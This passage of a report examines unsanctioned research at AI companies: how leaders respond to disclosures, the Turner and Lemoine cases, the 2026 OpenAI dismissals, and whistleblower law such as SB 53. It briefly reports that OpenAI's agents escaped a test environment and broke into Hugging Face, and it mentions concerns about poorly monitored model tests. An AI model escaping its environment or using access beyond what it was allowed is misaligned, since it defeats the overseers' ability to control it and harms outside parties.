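Supporters of looser rules argue that staff will speak up sooner when they have less to fear. Opponents argue that staff will use the freedom to start more hidden work and disclose it no earlier. In *Heedful proactivity*, Boe Lillegraven (2024) describes a similar trade-off in research on initiative at work. Individual freedom supposedly makes it easier to speak up, while formal control helps keep initiatives productive. The assumption about speaking up applies especially to jobs outside research and development, so it may not hold for AI researchers.

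The disagreement arises partly because "looser rules" can mean several things. With the same invented values as before, the timing model produces different results for each meaning.

| Change | Disclosing now | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −6 | 24.2 |
| No penalty if someone discovers the hidden work | −6 | 29.2 |
| Twice the gain from an approved idea that works | 4 | 60.2 |
| No loss from a rejection, and a 60% chance of early approval | 30 | 26 |

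Going easy on employees who get caught makes waiting to disclose more attractive and doesn't help those who want to ask permission. Employees will disclose sooner only if asking is safer and approval is more likely. Yet according to MIT Sloan Management Review, many R&D managers think underground projects are harmless and don't object as long as people do their official work.

The surveys give more support to the claim that freedom increases hidden work than to the claim that it leads to earlier disclosure. Globocnik and Salomo found more bootlegging where employees had strategic autonomy, and the study of 124 firms found more where managers encouraged people's own ideas. The evidence for earlier disclosure comes mainly from the theme in the Iranian interviews and from cases such as Claude Code, where the work was never hidden. Both claims could still be true, as in the example of the laboratory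 where early disclosures and hidden projects increased together.

Neptune tightened its rules, which provides a rough test from the opposite direction. Average time on unofficial projects then fell by roughly a sixth on the logarithmic measure in *Going Underground*. This suggests that stricter rules reduce hidden work, but people may also have become more reluctant to admit to it, even in an anonymous survey, and they had less reason to be cautious about what they had done three years earlier. One senior product developer there thought it was a mistake to ask management about anything new, because "they all say no". Stricter procedures give someone who expects that answer another reason not to ask.

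The evidence most consistently supports having senior managers involve themselves in early work. Their involvement was associated with less bootlegging in the 124 firms, and the Iranian interviewees linked it to earlier disclosure. At an AI developer, a head of research could regularly look at small experiments before anyone needs a large allocation of computing time. This becomes harder as a company grows. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's year there, and its senior researchers could not have followed the experiments of three times as many people in the same detail.

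## What leadership should do when hidden work is disclosed

Even if senior managers follow early work closely, they will learn of some projects only after an employee has finished them. Managers then have to judge both the result and the breach of procedure, while other employees with hidden projects watch how they do it.

### The steps in order

Whoever receives the disclosure should first establish what the employee did and with what access. A good written report covers most of this, but the recipient still needs to ask whether anything is running now, whether the employee used another team's data or accounts, and who has copies of the output. Everyone involved should keep their logs. Questions about why the employee skipped approval can wait, since someone who feels accused in the first conversation may leave things out.

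Leaders should address urgent hazards next, before anyone decides whether the result is right. Mainemelis describes a scientist at the Japanese company Nichia who defied written orders to stop his research on bright LED lighting. He built his own equipment, caused several explosions in his laboratory and eventually made a breakthrough. The value of the invention did not make the laboratory safe, and a manager who heard about the explosions should have halted the experiments that day. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be pausing a training run, cutting off an experimental agent's access to company systems, or restricting a model that customers are using. Leaders should tell the employee that such a step is temporary and isn't a judgment of the work.

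Different people should then judge the finding and the breach. Shukla and Kark (2020), in *Now You Do It, Now You Don't*, argue that an employee who defies an order threatens the supervisor's self-esteem and reputation. Their paper is theoretical, but it gives a good reason not to let that supervisor decide whether the idea works. They cite Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defence system, which Brigadier General Daniel Gold pushed ahead with in 2005 without full authorisation. Israel's State Comptroller criticised how the work had gone ahead, and Gold later won the Israel Defense Prize for leading it, and both judgments could be correct.

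Once someone competent has assessed the finding, the decision makers have four main choices.

| Decision | When it fits | What to tell the employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | The evidence would justify an official project | Who will run it, and whether the employee will work on it |
| Fund a small test | One more experiment could change the decision | The budget, the end date and what result would count as success |
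| Park | The idea is sound but the company has no capacity | What would reopen it, and when someone will look again |
| Stop | The idea is flawed, duplicates other work or is too dangerous | The reason, and whether the employee may resubmit it |

Leaders should not park a safety finding if they plan to release the model anyway. In the earlier example of a model that gave dangerous instructions in six of 300 attempts, they could fund another 300 attempts by someone else and restrict the model until the results are in. If they release it without the test, they should write down that they are accepting the risk and why.

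Every decision except an outright stop needs one named owner, and every disclosure needs a reply date. *In direct breach of managerial edicts*, a study of a software firm and a media agency in south-west England, gives examples of what happens without them. One developer's idea lost its backing when the manager who supported it left, because the successor wanted nothing to do with that manager. A product designer in the study compared proposing ideas to testing a black box, where you see what goes in but not what happens to it. If the owner misses the reply date, the question should go to the owner's boss without the employee having to chase it.

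The owner should record the result where other researchers can find it, even if the project fails. Dangerous details can go in a restricted file. Before an official team takes over, the owner should also record who had the idea, who did the work and who helped. In the Iranian interviews, employees delayed disclosure because they feared a supervisor would take the credit, and a software developer in the English study made a similar complaint about managers.

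### Rewarding the finding without rewarding the secrecy

If leaders reward a successful hidden project, they may encourage other employees to hide theirs. But punishing the person who disclosed it may teach others to keep quiet. In *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A*, Skaggs, Manz and colleagues (2018) describe the second mistake in general terms: organisations sometimes punish the behaviour they most want.

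Punishing employees who disclose hidden work is likely to suppress safety findings more than product ideas. In the timing model, an employee whose idea has passed its first test gains 76 by disclosing it, and would still come forward if leaders imposed a penalty of 50 for skipping approval. A researcher with an unwelcome safety finding has no project to gain. If a researcher who stays silent has a 10% chance of being discovered and penalized 50, the expected penalty for silence is 5. The researcher is then better off staying silent if the penalty for disclosing is above 5, unless conscience outweighs the difference.

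Mainemelis argues that firms which value creativity above obedience deal with the dilemma by responding inconsistently to people who defy orders. They punish some and ignore, forgive or reward others, and try to treat the creative work separately from the disobedience. Hewlett-Packard, for example, gave the engineer Charles House a "Medal of Defiance" for developing a large display screen. Market studies had predicted worldwide demand for no more than 50 displays, but the company had shipped 17,769. The citation praised House for defying the market research but didn't mention that he had also defied an order from co-founder David Packard to abandon the project.

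In this theory, the firm benefits from responding inconsistently. The rule stays in force because nobody can rely on forgiveness, and the firm gets some extra experiments at little expense while the employee carries most of the risk. These benefits largely disappear when the work concerns safety, because a researcher who can't predict the response has a reason to withhold a warning, and a dangerous experiment also puts other people at risk.

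Lin, Mainemelis and Kark (2016), in *Leaders' responses to creative deviance*, tested how such responses affect what employees do next. They added manipulating the employee as a fifth response, and studied 226 leader-employee pairs at two advertising firms in China.

| Leader's response | Effect on the employee's later defiance | Effect on later creative performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgiving | Yes | None reported |
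| Rewarding | None reported | Yes |
| Punishing | Yes | Yes |
| Ignoring | None reported | None reported |
| Manipulating | None reported | Yes |

The effects in the table could be increases or decreases, so the table isn't a recommendation to forgive or to punish. The study reports no effect of rewards on later defiance, which critics fear rewards will increase. Punishment affected both outcomes, so a manager who punishes someone to restore obedience may also change the quality of that person's creative work.

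Leaders' responses depended partly on how much they supported creativity in general, so it is hard to separate the effect of a response from the effect of having that kind of boss. The study also measured what the same employee did later, whereas the dilemma is largely about whether colleagues who hear what happened will disclose their own work.

The English interviews come closer to that question, though they covered only 14 people. Ten of them took part because colleagues had named them as exceptionally creative, and managers may indulge such people more than most. One designer kept working on an idea at home after being ordered to stop, wasn't reprimanded and was keen to do it again. A developer said his company had "zero-tolerance for disobedience", yet it had given an award to someone who finished an abandoned product in his spare time. The paper warns that employees who had been reprimanded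 for similar behaviour would probably see this as favouritism. It advises managers to explain in detail why they rejected an idea or punished someone.

Shukla and Kark add that a person who gets away with one breach may come to believe they can break other rules. This is a reason for leadership to respond to the breach in some way, even when the project succeeds.

Under a fair rule, leaders would judge the finding and the breach separately. An employee whose unsanctioned project succeeded would get the same bonus as if it had been approved, and the same penalty for misusing another team's data as if it had failed. Coming forward voluntarily should reduce the penalty. For a safety finding, leaders should waive any penalty for skipping approval if the researcher reported promptly and the test endangered nobody. The law may also forbid some penalties.

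One objection is that ambitious researchers would willingly accept a small, predictable penalty in order to pursue hidden work. This is a real risk with product ideas, and it is one reason to make it easier to ask permission first as well.

### Alex Turner's proposal to Google DeepMind

The same steps apply to the next two cases because in both, an employee brought senior leaders at Google work that nobody had requested, though neither case is a clear example of bootlegging.

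In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wanted any contract to restrict autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Working partly on vacation days, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and got comments from legal experts. He later described what happened in two essays, and in the longer one, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of other people's conduct.

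By Turner's account, he tried for about a week to send the proposal up through management. On 1 April he messaged Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't reply at first. After a reminder, one of them sent him to more junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He went back to the senior staff, pointed out that the Pentagon had set contractors a July deadline, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but he heard nothing more.

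News of Google's deal with the Pentagon broke on 27 April. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) says he learned of it late at night from a group chat and that Google never announced it internally. He left the company on 9 June.

If this account is accurate, Hassabis began well by answering a message from outside the usual chain and sending the proposal to people who could assess it. But nobody set a reply date, and each of the two people responsible could leave the answer to the other. Junior staff gave the proposal some assessment, but Turner never learned whether anyone senior had reached a view. He allows that there may have been a legitimate complication.

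Google may have had good reasons to reject the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused them. Confidential negotiations might also have limited what the policy staff could tell him, but the staff could still have said that they had considered the proposal and wouldn't use it.

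Google's public response dealt with the contract. According to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff in a memo that working with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. Walker was defending the decision to do military work, but he didn't explain there what was wrong with Turner's restrictions.

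Colleagues had little except the outcome to learn from. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, told Bloomberg that the company had encouraged worried staff to trust its leaders, but that it was "all left very broad" (reported in International Business Times UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). In July, sources who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation told Axios that the deal came up often in exit interviews (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Several employees have said publicly that they resigned over it (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). A refusal with reasons might not have kept any of them, but it would have shown the others that somebody senior reads such proposals.

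### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned to test the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language, came to believe that it was sentient. In April 2022 he gave executives a document making his case, based largely on his conversations with LaMDA. Google told The Washington Post that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him the evidence didn't support them.

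Lemoine took the matter outside the company and published an edited transcript of his conversations. Google put him on paid leave in June and dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

By Google's account, the company assessed the finding, replied, and judged the breach separately. Rejecting the finding was reasonable given the evidence. A chatbot trained on human writing can produce fluent claims about its feelings whether or not it has any, so more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't have settled the question. A useful reply would have explained this and described any evidence that might change the reviewers' minds.

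Google's public statements gave its conclusion but little of its reasoning, and most people heard about Lemoine's claim and his suspension at the same time. An employee with an unusual concern could easily have believed that Google had fired Lemoine for raising one. Google could have reduced that risk by giving staff a summary of the review and stating exactly which actions led to the dismissal.

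### Making it cheaper to ask first

Even a company that handles disclosures well will hear about many projects late if asking permission is slow or risky. In a survey of R&D staff at Ford, 45% had developed projects without a manager's consent between 2018 and 2021, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Four changes would make asking easier, though each has drawbacks and people could abuse it.

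| Remedy | Main cost | Likely abuse | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small computing budget for each researcher | Computing time, much of it spent on ideas that fail | Splitting a large project into small pieces, or topping up official work | A monthly cap and a one-line statement of purpose |
| Short review with a deadline | Time from senior researchers | Reviewers refuse everything they haven't had time to read | A written reason for every refusal |
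| Permission to resubmit | Repeated hearings for weak ideas | Sending in the same proposal until reviewers give way | New evidence or changed circumstances each time |
| Register of side experiments | Time spent on entries, and a greater risk of leaks | Managers use it to police staff or take ideas, and staff write vague entries | Dated entries that establish credit, with limited access |

Computing budgets for researchers needn't cost much. If 200 researchers each used a rented AI chip for 50 hours a month, at an assumed $3 an hour, the total would be $30,000 a month. That would pay for many evaluations and small training experiments, but not for testing ideas that require a large model.

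Approval of the budget has to be close to automatic. In the timing model, testing an idea in secret is worth 24.2 to the employee, while testing it on an automatic allowance is worth 33 because there is no risk of getting caught. If the employee has to apply instead, and would lose 20 and drop the idea if refused, applying is better than secrecy only when the chance of approval is above about 83%.

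Companies should also avoid tying bonuses to what researchers produce with the allowance. VCU News' *Less is more* describes research at Virginia Commonwealth University in which letting employees choose which of their creative ideas to pursue backfired when their pay depended on performance.

Reviews should be short. Turner's proposal to Google included a contract review body that could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Reviewing a small experiment should take less time. For low-risk work, a company could let the researcher start if nobody replies by the deadline, which would stop reviewers from blocking ideas by ignoring them. Dangerous experiments should still wait for explicit approval.

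A right to resubmit rejected projects with better evidence would help people like the 14 interviewees in Masoudnia's study who could not have returned to a rejected project. It might also keep some employees from pursuing rejected ideas in secret. MIT Sloan Management Review recounts that Toshiba's management turned down Tetsuya Mizoguchi's idea for a portable computer, and he developed the company's first laptop in secret. A right to resubmit would have given him a way to pursue the idea openly, although he would still have needed money to build a prototype.

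A register is useful for recording evaluations that find nothing, but it is also the easiest of the four remedies to ruin. If a manager uses an entry to reprimand someone for wasting time, others will stop making entries or describe their work as "miscellaneous testing". Only the few people who need to spot hazards and duplicated work should therefore have access, and managers shouldn't use the entries in performance reviews.

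A company could release computing time from the budget as soon as a researcher enters a project in the register. The researcher would then have a practical reason to disclose the project before running the first experiment, when they have not yet broken any rules and have little work to defend.

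## Confidentiality rules, reporting channels and legal protection

A researcher who skips approval can easily break other rules. Contracts and security policies limit what employees may use, copy and share, even when the result is valuable. The law protects some employees who report a danger, but they remain responsible for what they did to find it.

### What an employee owes the company

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) gives examples of misconduct that staff should report, including improper access to systems, mishandling restricted data, using unapproved communication channels, taking documents outside the company's IT system, and disclosing confidential information to third parties. Intentional violations of the company's policies on the safe testing of AI also count, so a hidden safety test could itself be misconduct.

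Suppose an engineer on a translation team borrows a colleague's login to test an unreleased model and finds that it helps users make a biological weapon. The engineer saves the transcripts on a personal laptop and shows them to a friend at another company. The finding might prevent a disaster, but borrowing the login, copying the transcripts and showing them to the friend are three separate breaches. If the engineer had used their own access, kept the transcripts on company systems and told the head of safety, they would have the same finding and might have broken only the rule requiring approval for the research.

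A contract can also restrict what people say after they leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Under section 2870 of California's Labor Code, employees can keep an invention that they developed entirely in their own time without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. There are two exceptions, which the Federal Circuit quotes in *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020). The employer can still claim an invention that relates to its business or its actual or demonstrably anticipated research, or one that results from work the employee did for it. Any part of a contract that claims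 more than this is unenforceable, according to the text on Justia.

These exceptions give AI researchers little protection. A better training method that someone devises at home, on their own computer, still relates to the employer's business. Employees who do unsanctioned research usually don't qualify anyway, because they use company time or equipment. *Labor Code section 2872*, as published by Public.Law, also places the burden of proof on the employee in any lawsuit, although it requires the employer to give written notice of the exemption when the employee signs the agreement.

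California law doesn't require employees to disclose their inventions, but Labor Code section 2871 allows employers to require this by contract, as long as they receive the disclosures in confidence. The duty can cover every invention made during the employment, even those the employee is entitled to keep. The law firm Hunton says such clauses guard against employees who conceal an invention until they have left.

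An employee whose contract requires them to disclose inventions may breach it if they wait for better evidence before disclosing unsanctioned research. How long they can wait depends on the wording, since one contract may require prompt disclosure and another may require it only on request. A failed safety test isn't normally an invention, so the same clause could require a researcher to disclose a faster training method but not a hazard.

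### Who and what SB 53 protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

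According to the text on FindLaw, the law forbids these companies to retaliate against a *covered employee* for certain reports, or to make any rule or contract that prevents such reports. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights that causes harm.

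*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that this definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to part of the safety team. Someone who runs an unsanctioned evaluation may have trouble qualifying if, like the translation engineer in the example, they are not responsible for safety incidents. The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

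A covered employee can report either of two things. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

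- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

This law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A researcher who gets a model to recite a textbook has therefore not found a catastrophic risk under the law.

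A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks or failing to follow its published safety framework.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof. The report can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Telling the direct manager is therefore enough for legal protection, even if the decision makers never hear about it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law doesn't explicitly protect employees who tell the public, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

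Employees outside the covered group can rely on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53. It might therefore protect the translation engineer for reporting that the company had ignored its safety framework, but not for reporting the weapon hazard alone.

### Anonymous reports and retaliation under SB 53

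Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a way to report these concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

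An employee can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that they have found a danger or a violation, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter standard. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. Unsanctioned evaluations are especially hard to report anonymously, because the details that make a report usable may match only one employee's test in the company's logs.

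SB 53 doesn't list the acts that count as retaliation. In court, the employee must show that their protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

Unsanctioned work may give a company a reason to dismiss an engineer other than the engineer's report. If the company has always dismissed people who borrow a login, it can more easily defend dismissing an engineer who did so. If it usually gives them a warning, the dismissal will look more like retaliation. Even where the law prevents a penalty for the report, a small penalty for the borrowed login could keep the engineer quiet.

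A court must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to order temporary relief while a case continues. The state's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of $500 million in revenue, so a lawsuit for damages is probably the greater deterrent.

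### The European Union and the federal bill

The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects whistleblowers in the EU. The EU's AI Act builds on it and adds a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The US Congress is considering a federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, not yet law |
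| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A potential breach of EU law | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, a security vulnerability, or a violation of federal AI law |

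EU law protects more people than SB 53 does, but only if they report a potential breach of the law. It can also protect someone who goes public. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, this protection may apply if the person has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It may also apply if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or lead someone to hide the evidence.

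The federal bill would better protect a researcher whose finding is serious but falls short of SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues argue that "substantial and specific" danger is a familiar test in federal law, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. They want stronger protection for AI employees and call this bill the strongest proposal so far.

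Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and in late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

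A House package could also affect SB 53. It would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to one sponsor's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Three findings under these rules

The table applies California law to three hypothetical findings from unsanctioned research at a large frontier developer. In each case the employee tells a manager and nobody outside the company.

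| Finding | Covered employee | Other employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model due for release on Friday gives expert help with a biological weapon that public sources don't offer | Protected | Protected only if they reasonably believe that the company is also breaking the law |
| An accounting assistant gets one invoice in 50 wrong | Protected only if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law | The same |
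| A new training method halves the cost of a model | Not protected | Not protected |

The covered employee with the biological weapon finding could also go to the attorney general without telling the company first. Posting the transcripts online would be much riskier, because it would have no explicit protection in California and would give the dangerous instructions to anyone who wanted them. An employee in the EU might have protection for a public warning about an imminent danger, but could give that warning without publishing the instructions.

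The accounting error could cost customers a lot of money without coming close to a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 might protect an employee who, for example, reasonably believed the company was illegally advertising an accuracy that it knew to be false. SB 53's own ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't help. The images that Shane Jones reported, first to Microsoft and later to a federal regulator, would probably also fall short of SB 53's threshold.

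The training method involves no danger or violation that the employee could report. The company probably owns the method, the contract may require the employee to disclose it, and showing it to a competitor would breach confidentiality. If the employee discloses it to the company, what happens next depends entirely on how leaders treat the missing approval.

### Company channels

Company policies can cover findings that the law doesn't. OpenAI's policy applies to contractors and interns as well as employees, and defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include misleading outputs that could cause harm, a category that might include the accounting error. The policy prohibits retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation.

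OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions. They can also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply. Compliance checks whether the right decision makers have enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. This could help a researcher whose manager did not pass on a finding.

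OpenAI's policy is less helpful when a release is close. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns.

On the web page that introduces the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its agreements still forbid employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy allows employees to report to government authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first.

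The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, called OpenAI's expanded Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. But the policy did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. AIWI also doubted that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court in cases where the law did not protect them.

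AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, even internally. It cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Far more people may report internally than externally, so this figure doesn't show that internal reports are riskier. A lawyer can tell a researcher whether the finding qualifies for protection and which documents they may keep. If the hazard is urgent, the researcher should warn someone who can act while looking for a lawyer.

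Employees at other companies may have less guidance on how to report concerns. In January 2026, AIWI said that Anthropic had published a policy for reporting violations of its safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private.

Safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, also vary in what they promise staff who speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from other high-risk industries. The median overall score was 18%. On support for speaking up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

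In its framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous route for reporting violations, protection from retaliation and a way to reach the board if a report concerned the executive in charge of the framework. Most frameworks lacked such commitments. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and none committed the company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match what companies do. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to prevent retaliation. Its separate Raising Concerns Policy does make that promise, so the 25% score understates what OpenAI has told its staff.

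### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, examine its records of the incident. Korbak was the main technical contact for that investigation.

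OpenAI was also looking for the source of a leak behind a 1 September story in The Information about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help examine the records. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

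OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied dismissing the three employees for raising concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, it described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the employees had made public. OpenAI also said they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

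All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had warned about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

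Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

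OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes each person mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The company may have undisclosed evidence, or it may have punished the three for conduct they reasonably thought was allowed.

In an open letter, the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later said colleagues had told them they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. Nobody has measured how widespread this fear is, but a cautious employee would struggle to tell from OpenAI's explanation what is safe to share.

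*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dispute on 29 October. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising safety concerns. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, about poor monitoring of model tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

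In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and another researcher for alleged leaks. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what information OpenAI accused them of leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claimed that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi.

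Neither case shows how OpenAI treats unsanctioned research. The public accusations concern access to information and communication with outsiders, and nobody has said that OpenAI dismissed these people for running an unapproved experiment. Korbak was doing assigned work with METR, and Balesni says that executives and board members supported his work.

The 2026 case shows that permission to work with an outsider can leave important limits unclear. An employee may be allowed to discuss an incident with METR but not the design of the model involved, or to speak to someone but not on Signal. METR isn't a government authority, so telling it about a hazard wouldn't count as a report to one under SB 53 or OpenAI's policy.

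The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic published part of such a rule in October 2026, when it agreed to give METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A complete rule would also name the approved communication channels and someone who can quickly answer questions about unclear cases.

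## Estimating how much work stays hidden

A company that makes disclosure easier will want to know whether staff now disclose a larger share of their hidden work, but it can't tell from the number of disclosures alone. Suppose 12 employees at a laboratory each disclose an unsanctioned project in a year. Those 12 projects would be most of the total if staff had started 15, but only a tenth if they had started 120. If disclosures fell to three the next year, staff might have had less to hide, or they might have become more afraid.

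The car maker Ford had a system for collecting staff ideas, but half the employees didn't know about it and the other half ignored it, according to a researcher quoted in Utrecht University's *Underground innovation*. The entries alone would have suggested that Ford's staff had few projects of their own. One trainee had built an app that cut a test procedure from five hours to five minutes. He told nobody because he thought he had only solved his own problem. A supervisor found out by noticing him use his phone.

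Interviews with known bootleggers can't reveal the total amount of hidden work either. Masoudnia identified 15% of the people he approached as bootleggers, but he had sought out likely candidates, and some of them probably didn't admit bootlegging to a stranger.

### Estimates from other industries

The 45% figure for unofficial projects among Ford's R&D staff covers 2018 to 2021 and is based on responses from 929 of 3,703 employees (25%). The researchers collected data on 420 of these projects, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *New MIT SMR Research Details How Managers Can and Must Mine Underground* (2023). Since 420 is 45% of 929, each person with such a project seems to have described one. The sample came from two sites in Germany and one in the UK. According to de Jong and colleagues, it included support staff such as secretaries and test-track operators, so the figure doesn't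 describe researchers alone.

Sources differ on what the 45% measures. MIT Sloan Management Review describes projects developed "without a manager's consent", while Utrecht University describes projects that management "had not formally commissioned". A manager can consent to work that nobody commissioned, and one of the researchers said that how much supervisors knew was a grey area. The 45% may therefore include a good deal of off-roadmap work that managers tolerated, and some that decision makers knew about.

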